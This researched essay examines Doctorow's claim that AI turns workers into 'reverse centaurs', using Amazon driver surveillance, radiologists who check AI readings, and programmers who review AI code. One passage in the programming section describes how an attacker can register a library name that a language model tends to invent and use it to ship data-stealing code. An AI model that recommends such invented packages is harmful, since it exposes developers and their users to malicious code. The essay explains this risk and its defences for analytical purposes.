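At the start of a shift, the driver logs in to an Amazon phone app by face scan. Rosenblum reports in *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell's "1984" Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans* (2026) that the app lists every package and stop in order. The Driver.i, a camera unit made by Netradyne, sits on the windshield. A former driver explains in Jacobin's *Amazon Is Perfecting Total Surveillance of Its Workforce* (2026) that one lens faces the road, one faces the driver and two face the sides. The unit records for the whole route. Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, reports that 16 behaviors, including tailgating and U-turns, make it upload footage. The driver hears a warning at once, and the video goes to Amazon, the driver and the driver's employer.

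A separate phone app, Mentor, scores each person's driving from GPS data, and its scores can conflict with the camera footage. A driver whom researchers call Pablo braked hard because a truck was coming toward him in his lane. The footage cleared him, but his Mentor score still fell from 850 to about 650, and his manager didn't know how to restore it. Pablo concluded that next time he should crash to protect his score. Wilkins's *Amazon Tells Driver to Keep Delivering Packages Amid Raging Wildfire* takes the story from interviews by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a research group critical of the industry.

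The camera makes mistakes too. One driver told Fortune (2023) that a colleague had received a phone-use violation for scratching his beard. Business Insider describes drivers who covered the lenses with stickers, or wore sunglasses so the camera couldn't misread their eyes.

Doctorow seems to have overstated the technology in March 2021, when he wrote that the cameras judged drivers by "junk-science microexpression detection". Detecting tailgating doesn't require analyzing facial expressions. The drivers' accounts support the simpler complaint that fairly ordinary detectors raise false alarms and drivers have trouble getting the penalties reversed.

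### Who employs the drivers

Amazon's delivery drivers work for small contractors, which Amazon calls Delivery Service Partners. Doctorow counted 158,000 drivers at 2,500 of these companies in 2021, and Rosenblum puts the number of Amazon's US delivery drivers at a quarter of a million in November 2026. Amazon sets the contractors' prices, delivery standards and routes.

The contractors can hardly refuse, because a contractor that loses Amazon has no business left. The Teamsters' *Amazon NY WARN Act Study* (2026), from the union that is trying to organize the drivers, argues that a contractor's only asset is its contract with Amazon. Doctorow gives another reason in *Checking in on the state of Amazon's chickenized reverse-centaurs* (Pluralistic, October 2025), saying that the owners borrow heavily to buy vans they can't use for anything else. He is probably wrong about the loans, since Schneider,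 Weil and colleagues report in *Amazon Drives Low Wages* (2025) that Amazon leases vans to the contractors, and the Teamsters complain that it requires very little starting capital.

A low score hurts both the driver and the contractor. Multichannel Merchant's *Amazon Ups Surveillance of Contract Drivers* reports that drivers with low Mentor scores can lose days or hours. Some also lose the perk of a full shift's pay when they finish early. If enough drivers score badly, the contractor falls in Amazon's ranking and misses out on the best routes. Johnny, another driver in DAIR's interviews, lost his job after a faulty sensor reported seven times that his seatbelt was off.

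Doctorow adds that Amazon pays contractors 50 cents a parcel when their drivers obey the apps perfectly, and 10 cents or nothing when they don't. Amazon must also pay them in other ways, because 300 parcels at 50 cents bring in $150, less than the roughly $190 a driver earns in ten hours. But the per-parcel payment could easily make the difference between a profit and a loss, so contractors have a good reason to enforce Amazon's scores.

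Doctorow called these drivers "chickenized reverse-centaurs" in Pluralistic in March 2021. Chickenization is a labor economics term for the position of American poultry farmers who can sell to only one processor. The processor dictates the chicks, the feed and the housing, and the farmer learns the price only when the birds are grown. In this version of the example, the contractor is trapped as well as the driver.

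Doctorow kept using the drivers as an example for years. Pluralistic (2023) lists them beside warehouse workers whose wristbands buzz to direct their hands. By the Washington speech, he had dropped the contractors from the example but kept the cameras. Ars Technica's *How to burst the AI bubble* (2026) introduced his new book with this shorter version. The book contrasts the delivery van with Doctorow's own car and its optional lane warning, according to Ethics Unwrapped.

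### Pace, pay and injuries

A comparison with UPS and FedEx suggests that the shorter version leaves out too much. Schneider and colleagues used surveys from 2020 to 2024 of 279 drivers for Amazon, 1,659 for UPS and 1,359 for FedEx. About 75 percent of the Amazon drivers said their employer monitored the quality of their work, compared with 60 percent at UPS and 55 percent at FedEx. About 60 percent of the Amazon drivers got feedback on their speed from a device more than once a week, twice the share among FedEx workers.

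UPS drivers also work under a good deal of surveillance, but their jobs are much better. They earned $35 an hour on average, against $19 for Amazon's drivers. Only 2 percent of them had been with the company for less than a year, compared with 46 percent at Amazon. Neither group chose its software, but UPS drivers have a union and can change the routes the software suggests, for example to deliver an awkward package early.

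The Amazon sample is small, the researchers recruited drivers through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, and some of the drivers were freelancers using their own cars. But the pay gap is too large to blame on sampling. It supports Doctorow's view that power matters more than the technology, and he would make the point better if his example included the contractors.

The pace is fast. Doctorow's figure of 300 packages in ten hours works out to one every two minutes, including the driving, and drivers told DAIR that they urinate in bottles to keep up. Occupational Health & Safety's *Nearly 1 in 5 Amazon Delivery Contractors Injured in 2021* (2022) reports that the contractors' injury rate rose from 13.3 per 100 workers in 2020 to 18.3 in 2021. The numbers come from *The Worst Mile* (2022), in which the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, analyzed reports to the federal safety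 regulator. The Columbian, using the coalition's figures for 2020, reported that Amazon's contract drivers were injured more often than UPS's. It also reported that Washington State's regulator had tied injuries at Amazon to the pace of work, a finding the company appealed.

Amazon says the cameras are for safety. When it began installing them, it told Claims Journal (2021) that real-time alerts would protect drivers and the public. In 2023 it told Fortune that collisions had fallen by 35 percent. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in 2022 that Amazon's injury rates were a little lower than the average for its delivery peers. But the Strategic Organizing Center objected that his comparison left out the contractors' drivers, according to Silicon UK's *Amazon Drivers Risk Increasing Number Of Injuries*.

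Fewer collisions and more injuries can both be true, because drivers also strain their backs, slip on steps and get bitten by dogs, which a windshield camera doesn't prevent. Amazon's figure is a simple before-and-after comparison, so other changes may explain some of the fall. The union figures don't isolate the effect of the cameras either, so they are better evidence that the job is dangerous than that the surveillance makes it dangerous.

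The National Labor Relations Board brought a case in California to have Amazon declared a joint employer of the drivers. In January 2024, a bipartisan group of senators criticized the company for "control without responsibility", according to Vote Smart's *Baldwin Joins Bipartisan Group of Senators in Calling Out Amazon's Mistreatment* (2024).

Amazon didn't need a chatbot for any of this. It was installing the cameras well before ChatGPT came out, and UPS had GPS in its vehicles in 1991. The vans are evidence of how an employer with more power than its workers uses automation, but not of whether a language model can do anyone's job. Better software wouldn't necessarily help the drivers. A more accurate camera would stop confusing beards with phones, but Amazon could also use it to enforce the same pace more strictly.

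### The summer reading list

Doctorow's example of a reverse centaur who works with a language model comes from a newspaper supplement. In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list on which most of the books did not exist. A chatbot had invented the titles and attributed them to real authors. The list came from King Features, a Hearst company that sells material to newspapers, and the *Sun-Times* newsroom had neither written nor approved it.

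Readers mocked the freelance writer whose name was on the list, and he took the blame and apologized. Doctorow (2025), in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, highlights the journalist Jason Koebler's observation that the writer had produced nearly all of the 64-page supplement. Koebler had worked on similar lists as an intern at the *Washington Monthly*, in a team of three supported by an experienced editor and a fact-checking department.

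Doctorow concludes that nobody could have done all that work without AI, and that the writer's real job was to take the blame for the machine's mistakes. The workload is good evidence that Hearst wasn't paying for much checking, but it is harder to tell whether Hearst was paying for a scapegoat. Doctorow admits he doesn't know whether anyone told the writer to use AI. King Features said its policy forbade using AI to create content, and it stopped working with the writer.

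That is awkward for Doctorow, because the writer appears to have picked the tool himself. In the same post, Doctorow says that centaurs may use AI badly, like a cyclist who rides like a maniac, but the choice is still theirs. By that test, the writer was a centaur who made a bad choice, unless his workload left him no other way to finish, which would make him a reverse centaur. Control over the workload matters as well as the choice of tool, because a ban on AI gives a writer little freedom if he can't meet the deadline without AI.

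In a July 2026 interview (McGuirk, 2026), Doctorow says that automation led by workers tends to serve quality, because workers use the time they save to do the job better, while automation led by owners tends to serve quantity.

### Does choice explain the opposite experiences?

Doctorow uses the reading list to support his claim that people like AI when they choose it and hate it when a boss imposes it. He gives himself as an example of someone who chose to use it. He wanted to quote something he had heard on a podcast but couldn't remember which one, so he ran 30 hours of audio through Whisper, a free transcription model, on his laptop. An hour or two later he searched the transcripts, found the quote and checked it against the recording.

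His explanation is plausible, but a simpler one would also produce this pattern. Suppose a tool helps 40 of 100 workers and hinders the other 60. If everyone is free to choose, the 40 keep it and praise it, while the rest quietly drop it. If the boss makes everyone use it, the 60 complain. Doctorow could fairly say that this is his point, since centaurs drop a tool when it isn't useful. But in this case a better tool would remove most of the complaints even if the boss still decided everything, which it wouldn't do if the problem were an impossible quota.

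His two writers differ in workload as well as freedom. Doctorow needed one quotation and could check it by listening to a few seconds of audio, while the freelancer had 64 pages to check. Skill is another possible explanation. In the Washington speech, Doctorow says that the programmers who love AI are nearly all senior people who decide for themselves how to use it. If he is right, experience and choice go together, and we can't tell from his examples which of them makes the programmers happy.

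An experiment could separate these explanations. An employer would ask all its workers whether they wanted a tool, then give it to a random half of them regardless of their answers. It would also raise the quota for a random half of each group. If reluctant users were unhappy even at the old quota, imposing the tool would be a problem in itself. If willing users became just as unhappy once the quota rose, the workload would be the cause. Comparing novices with experts on the same task would show how much the effect depends on skill.

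*Generative AI at Work* (2023), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed about 5,000 customer support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies, which the agents could ignore. Agents who had it resolved 14 percent more problems an hour on average. The gain was 34 percent for the least experienced and close to nothing for the most experienced. Agents with the assistant were also less likely to quit, so a tool that management brings in doesn't have to make people miserable. But the study doesn't show what would have happened if the agents had been required to follow the suggestions.

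Amazon is introducing glasses that guide drivers to the right package and doorstep and take a picture every few seconds. *Amazon smart glasses will photograph homes, with no opt-out* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants 5,000 drivers wearing them by the end of 2026 and more than 20,000 a year later. Amazon says wearing them is voluntary. The former driver in Jacobin dislikes the surveillance but expects the glasses to make sorting through an overpacked van less annoying.

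The first volunteers will probably like the glasses more than later drivers do, because people who expect to like them will volunteer first. Their answers would be more informative if they were asked again after a contractor had made the glasses compulsory or Amazon had added stops to their routes.

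## Radiologists who check an AI's diagnoses

Doctorow uses radiology as an example to argue that AI can't do skilled jobs. The subject is personal for him because he has cancer, though he says it is very treatable. In his Washington speech, posted on Pluralistic, he imagines two ways his own hospital might use AI.

In the first, radiologists who each read about 100 X-rays a day keep reading them, and the AI gives an instant second opinion. If the AI's result suggests that a radiologist has missed a tumor, the radiologist looks again. This takes time, so each radiologist reads only 98 X-rays a day, but the hospital finds more tumors. Doctorow says he would be delighted with this use of AI.

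In the other scenario, a salesman persuades the hospital's chief executive to fire nine-tenths of the radiologists. The hospital saves $20 million a year, pays the AI company $10 million and keeps the rest. The remaining radiologists approve and sign the AI's diagnoses. If the AI misses a tumor, the radiologist takes the blame as the "human in the loop", the person assigned to check the machine's output.

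Doctorow's figures imply a payroll of about $22 million. The average US radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). At that salary, the hospital would have about 39 radiologists and would keep four. Each of the four would have to sign about 1,000 scans a day, or one every 29 seconds of an eight-hour shift.

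The second-opinion hospital needs about 2 percent more of its radiologists' time, worth roughly $450,000 a year, and also has to pay for the software. Doctorow argues that nobody invests hundreds of billions of dollars to make radiology more expensive, even if it becomes more accurate. Investors expect the AI companies to take a share of the wages that their customers stop paying.

This reasonably explains the size of the investment, but hospitals do buy second opinions. Roughly half of US radiologists use AI in some capacity, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* (2026). The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiology down, because someone has to work out which of its findings are real. Doctorow would welcome something close to this arrangement.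 It supports a business, but one too small to justify what investors have paid.

Doctorow's claim that a salesman can sell a hospital software that doesn't work has good support from outside radiology. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' judgment, Sánchez (2026) describes the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alarms were false. Doctors saw one alarm at a time and couldn't tell how bad its overall record was. However, the case doesn't show that hospitals will fire doctors to pay for such software.

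### Rare errors and the person who signs

Doctorow thinks the remaining radiologists would fail at checking the AI's diagnoses because people can't stay alert for things that rarely happen, a problem he calls automation blindness. His example is American airport security. Screeners are very good at spotting water bottles, which they see all day, but they miss the guns and bombs that government testers smuggle through.

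Suppose the AI is wrong about one scan in 200. A radiologist who signs 1,000 scans a day then has to find five errors among 995 correct results. One who approves everything without looking will be right 99.5 percent of the time, so the hospital might not notice for a long while. Programmers who check AI-written code have a similar problem.

In screening, an AI's errors can be even rarer. David Lubarsky, who runs a hospital network in Westchester, New York, says that when the network's AI clears a woman who isn't at high risk of breast cancer, it is wrong about three times in 10,000. A radiologist checking 100 of those results each working day would see over 3,300 correct ones for each missed cancer, or one missed cancer about every seven weeks.

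But "impossibility" is too strong. Fewer than one in 100 women who come for breast screening has cancer, and radiologists without AI still find about three-quarters of the cancers. AI changes the task because the radiologist already has an answer, usually a correct one, and a boss who may want them to accept it quickly.

Doctorow describes the radiologist who signs the AI's diagnoses as an "accountability sink". The term comes from the writer Dan Davies, who uses it in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) for arrangements that separate people harmed by a decision from anyone who could answer for it. For example, an airline passenger who has lost a seat can shout at the gate agent, but the agent only applies a policy and can't change it.

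The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" fits the radiologist better. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its makers. The hospital executive who bought the AI escapes blame both in Davies's case, where nobody seems to be responsible, and in Elish's, where the wrong person is held responsible.

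Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable for following an AI's wrong recommendation, and also for rejecting a right one. The body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. It is too early to know whether courts will blame the doctors, the hospitals or the software companies.

### Experiments with wrong suggestions

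Several experiments have tested what radiologists do when the AI is wrong. In one by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They were shown ratings that the researchers had made up but presented as a new AI's. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly, as Sánchez reports it.

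| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These large drops show automation bias, which means deferring to a machine's answer even when the evidence contradicts it. They don't demonstrate automation blindness in Doctorow's sense, which involves missing rare errors, because nearly a third of the suggestions in the main test were wrong. The readers also knew that their mistakes wouldn't harm any patients, and might have been more careful in a clinic.

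An AI can also mislead by failing to flag a cancer. Ten readers from Britain's breast-screening program examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. This result is closer to what would happen in Doctorow's cost-cutting hospital, although the sample was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

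Experience may offer better protection against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for weak, bulging blood vessels in 20 brain scans. When the AI had raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable 63 percent of the time when working alone, but only 23 percent when they could see the AI's marks. Very experienced readers did so 63 percent of the time either way. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, but the pattern fits Doctorow's worry that employers most want to replace expensive senior workers, who are the most likely to catch a machine's mistakes.

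Training doesn't reliably solve the problem. In another trial, 44 doctors received suggestions from a language model on six cases. For half the doctors, researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions on three of those cases. These doctors reasoned less accurately than the others, even though everyone in the trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI. In a separate experiment, wrong advice misled doctors about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

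### The Swedish screening trial

All these experiments contained far more AI errors than a working clinic would see. They show how much harm a wrong suggestion can do, but whether AI helps on balance also depends on the cases in which it is right. MASAI, a randomized trial of 105,934 women in Sweden's breast-screening program, measured the overall effect. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results.

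Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, the software estimated each woman's risk and sent her mammogram to either one radiologist or two. It also marked suspicious areas for them.

| | Two radiologists, no AI | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers that surfaced later, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
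| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload (no AI = 100) | 100 | 56 |

The cancers that surfaced later are "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. They are an important check because they include the cancers that everyone overlooked. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but the trial makes it unlikely that AI raised the rate of interval cancers by more than 18 percent.

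The trial doesn't show how much the extra detection helps patients. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 surfaced between screenings. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. MASAI didn't measure deaths or unnecessary treatment.

Still, Doctorow leaves out this third kind of hospital, which saves labor and finds more cancers. It avoids the worst conditions of his cost-cutting hospital because at least one radiologist still examines every mammogram, but it saves much less than nine-tenths of the work. Most American clinics use only one reader, so they have no second reading to cut.

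The lead author hopes the radiologists will use the time for other clinical work and shorten patients' waits, according to AJMC's *Change is Coming*. A hospital could just as easily cut jobs, and Doctorow is right that the software doesn't determine which happens.

### Endoscopists on days without AI

His book also cites a study of how AI affects doctors' own skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers. These doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Late in 2021 the centers introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, but they used it only on certain days.

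The study compared examinations done without AI before and after that change. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before it, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after it. The result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, who suspected that the doctors had come to rely too much on the AI, according to Fortune (2025).

The study didn't assign doctors to use AI at random, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, for example, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The drop persisted after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that they didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

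A later Norwegian trial didn't find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimeters in 28.3 percent of patients before they used the software and 27.2 percent after they stopped, a difference that chance could easily explain. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, that was about where they had started.

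Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, and the Norwegian paper suggests how both findings could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Doctors who have the software half the time may get a little careless on the other days, then recover once they stop using it. If the damage is temporary, there is less reason for one of Doctorow's fears about a crash, that hospitals would lose the AI after their doctors had forgotten how to work without it.

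The Polish study is also weak evidence for automation blindness, because nobody was checking a machine's output on the days it measured.

### Radiologists' jobs and pay

In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five or ten years. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has instead grown by about 10 percent in a decade. Their average pay rose 9 percent in 2025. In May 2026 there were 7,469 job openings, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days.

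Demand explains much of this. Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI made imaging faster and cheaper. Radiologists also advise other doctors, and some perform procedures. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* explains that reading a scan can mean comparing it with an ultrasound from four months ago and an MRI from two years ago.

These figures support Doctorow against Hinton, but they fit poorly with his claim that bosses will fire people whether or not the AI works. As of late 2026, no hospital appears to have fired nine-tenths of its radiologists. American hospitals have a strong reason not to, since Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

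Some hospital executives want to change the rules. In March 2026, Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said they could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if regulators allowed it. He expects "major savings", according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace radiologists*. The head of a small Brooklyn hospital with little money called the idea a "game-changer". The radiologist Mohammed Suhail replied that executives like Katz were "easily duped by AI companies" and that patients would die.

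Katz is an excellent example of the boss Doctorow describes, who accepts the sales pitch. But Katz's plan differs from that of the hospital in Doctorow's speech. The AI would read every mammogram first, radiologists would look only at those it called abnormal, and nobody would sign for the rest. If executives kept radiologists mainly to take the blame, as Doctorow suggests, they wouldn't be asking for permission to do without the signature. At present, radiologists seem to stay involved because the rules require it.

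Katz's arrangement would also largely avoid automation blindness, because cancers are fairly common among abnormal mammograms. In an early analysis of MASAI, more than one in four women called back in the AI group had cancer. The danger is that nobody would see the cancers in mammograms that the AI had cleared.

Europe is closer to allowing this. In September 2026 the German company Vara received certification for an AI that reports some mammograms as normal without a radiologist's review, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026). When AI read mammograms on its own in a Spanish study of real screening, cancer detection rose by over 15 percent and the callback rate by around 14 percent, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. The researchers warned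 that clinics would need extra quality checks if radiologists no longer looked at many of the images.

### When the AI does better alone

Doctorow assumes that the human check is worth having and that the hospital sabotages it by demanding too much speed. But a check can also make the results worse. Let $c$ be the share of the AI's errors that the checker corrects, and $o$ the share of its correct results that the checker wrongly overrules. The check reduces the number of errors only if

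$$e\,c > (1-e)\,o.$$

In the earlier example, the AI made five errors in 1,000 scans. Suppose the radiologist catches two of them, about the rate in the British eye-tracking study. The check then reduces the total number of errors only if the radiologist wrongly overrules fewer than two of the 995 correct results. As the AI becomes more accurate, that limit falls. A hospital might still want the check, because missing a tumor is much worse than ordering an unnecessary second scan.

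In one trial, GPT-4 working alone did better than doctors who could consult it. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors six written cases. Sánchez reports that those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those with only the usual reference materials. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The doctors with access may have asked it poor questions or dismissed its correct answers, but the trial didn't test these explanations.

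GPT-4 is now an old model. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in *Science* that compared the company's MAI-DxO system with general physicians on simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 percent of the time, and the physicians, who had reference materials, were right 36 percent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. Specialists might have done better, and a simulated patient doesn't panic, forget symptoms or need a physical examination. But the gap is too large to say that such a system can't diagnose.

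Doctorow's claim that "AI can't do your job" was already doubtful for breast screening when he gave the speech. According to AuntMinnie, a 2023 Swedish study found that AI alone did about as well as two radiologists. He is still right about a radiologist's whole job, which includes talking to patients and performing procedures. But a hospital may need fewer radiologists even if AI does only part of the job. If software takes over half the work of 40 radiologists, the hospital can manage with about 20, unless it finds more work for them, as American hospitals have done so far.

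This also creates a political problem for him. He advises workers to win public support by stressing that the AI will do worse work, which gives patients and radiologists a shared interest. He concedes that someone worried about cancer might accept the loss of 32,000 radiologists' jobs for cheap, plentiful radiology, because the point of radiology is to fight cancer. If AI reads scans better than people, that patient has a good reason to side with the hospital. Doctorow could still object that the hospital and the AI company split the $20 million in his example evenly, while the patients and the dismissed radiologists get nothing.

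## Programmers who review AI-written code

No hospital has yet carried out the plan in Doctorow's radiology example, but software companies have come much closer. In the Washington speech, on Pluralistic, he starts with the programmers who love AI. One of them might need a web page to look the same in several versions of several browsers, which is fiddly to arrange but easy to check. The AI writes the style files, and the programmer checks the page in each browser. These programmers are centaurs because they decide which jobs to hand over, and they keep the hard puzzles they enjoy.

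Doctorow says employers want the opposite. They want to dismiss many programmers and make the rest cover the work, which is only possible if the AI solves the hard puzzles and the humans spend their days reading its code. He expects senior programmers to be dismissed first, because they cost the most. They also challenge their employers, like the people at Google who protested against a Pentagon contract in 2018.

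Doctorow thinks bosses have two other motives. In his list of the book's arguments, he writes that they are still angry about the decades when programmers were scarce and bosses had to pretend to like them. He also told the Washington audience that "firing coders is an ad for AI." Programmers are among the best-paid and most sought-after employees anywhere, so when a company that sells AI dismisses its own, customers will wonder whom else AI could replace.

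### An invented library name

Programmers rarely write all their own code, and instead rely partly on libraries, which are packages of code that other people publish under fixed names. Suppose the libraries for reading different kinds of document all have names that put the file format before the task, except for one that uses a different order. A language model that has learned the pattern will probably get the exception wrong and write a regular name that no library has. An attacker who guesses this can publish harmful code under that name. The next program that uses the name will download the attacker's code, which could steal users' data.

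Doctorow calls AI a "word guessing program" that always picks the most likely next word, so he expects its mistakes to look exactly like working code. When it invents a name, the name even looks more correct than the real one. He thinks a senior programmer who knows about such names might notice one.

This is a good example of how a plausible error gets past a reader, but a company doesn't have to rely on a reader to catch it. If no library has the name, the program fails the first time it runs. If an attacker has claimed the name, the company can block it with a list of approved libraries, and a computer can check every name against that list without the lapses of a tired reviewer. A bug may look like correct code, but it makes the program behave differently, so running the program gives evidence that reading the code doesn't.

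### From slower to faster

The best early experiment supported Doctorow. In the first half of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers to work on their own projects. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but the programmers thought it had sped them up, misjudging its effect by about 40 percentage points.

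That was respectable evidence when Doctorow gave his speech in December 2025, but it describes tools from early that year. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten who returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and the newcomers took 4 percent less. Either result could be due to chance. METR also thinks both figures probably understate the time saved, because 30 to 50 percent of the programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One compared working the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made programmers more reluctant to do those tasks. People who avoid paid work rather than program by hand clearly aren't using AI because a boss makes them, but their preference is weak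 evidence that AI makes them faster, because programmers in the first trial badly misjudged their own speed.

Self-reported gains from AI have kept rising. In spring 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The two estimates can differ because people use AI to do things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that didn't need one. METR's staff, who know how wrong such guesses have been, reported the smallest gains of any group.

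Records of finished work are more reliable. Programmers at large companies submit their changes as "pull requests", which colleagues check before merging them into the main code. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied engineers at Microsoft who began using coding agents in January 2026. An agent edits files and runs commands on its own until the task is done. The engineers merged about 24 percent more pull requests than expected from a comparison with non-users, and the gain lasted throughout the four-month study. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns the maker of one of the two agents studied.

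In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. The official target was merged pull requests, so developers could have gamed it by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but they didn't. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, while the number each active developer submitted per month rose from 21.2 to 44.3.

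AI accounted for only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output with that developer's earlier output and with coworkers' output in the same month. They estimated that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 by April 2026, though they are more confident that AI raised output than they are about how much. The gain was about the same for junior and senior engineers. It averaged 44 percent in code the company had started since 2022 but only 12 percent in older code, and the 12 percent gain could be due to chance. The difference between newer and older code may partly explain why METR's first volunteers, who worked on mature projects, did so badly.

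### Who reads the code

The company could use AI to write unlimited code, but it had a limited number of people to review it. Each reviewer's workload doubled, and the way they reviewed code changed.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | 50% | 50% |
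| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Doctorow predicted this part fairly well. People approve AI-written code they have barely had time to read, and the official measure of success, the number of merged pull requests, doesn't reflect the change.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company that summer. Fifty-six percent found code review more draining than before programmers used AI, while 24 percent disagreed. Sixty-two percent said it felt less like mentoring. Some programmers had never looked at the code they submitted, so they couldn't answer questions about it and passed the reviewer's comments on to their AI. One reviewer came close to describing a reverse centaur, complaining of having become "a pass through back to these LLMs".

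But automation blindness, the failure to stay alert for rare errors that Doctorow feared in radiology, doesn't explain much of this, because the errors aren't rare. More than a quarter of the developers said they met subtly incorrect code at least half the time. They struggle with the number and size of the pull requests and the pressure to approve them quickly. An employer could help by giving them more time, but can't do much about human attention.

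The AI reviewers helped with quality, according to most of the people who used them, but not with the workload. Developers who used AI for reviewing had no less trouble keeping up than those who didn't. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of such tools on known defects from real projects, found that the best one detects only about a third of them. Using several should help. If three tools each catch a third of the defects and their misses are unrelated, together they miss

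$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 \approx 30\%.$$

If the reviewers all overlook the same defects, together they still miss 67 percent. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) raises this concern about companies that let one model write code and another approve it, and recommends separate tests and security checks for risky changes.

It is less clear whether the code itself has got worse. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that within 90 days of merging, people had undone 11.5 percent of the changes written by humans, 6.1 percent of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5 percent of those by an agent called Devin. Three other agents did about as well as humans. The agents dated from July 2025 or earlier, and their users may have given them easier work. He and colleagues also found no rise in the share of undone changes at their company.

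On the other hand, *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research on AI programming, describes data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI, in which bugs and incidents grew several times faster than output. The two kinds of evidence may be compatible, because a team that finds a bug often patches it without undoing the original change. At the company with the doubling target, bug fixes per developer grew faster than other work. But developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, so some of the extra fixes may have dealt with old bugs that nobody had found time to fix.

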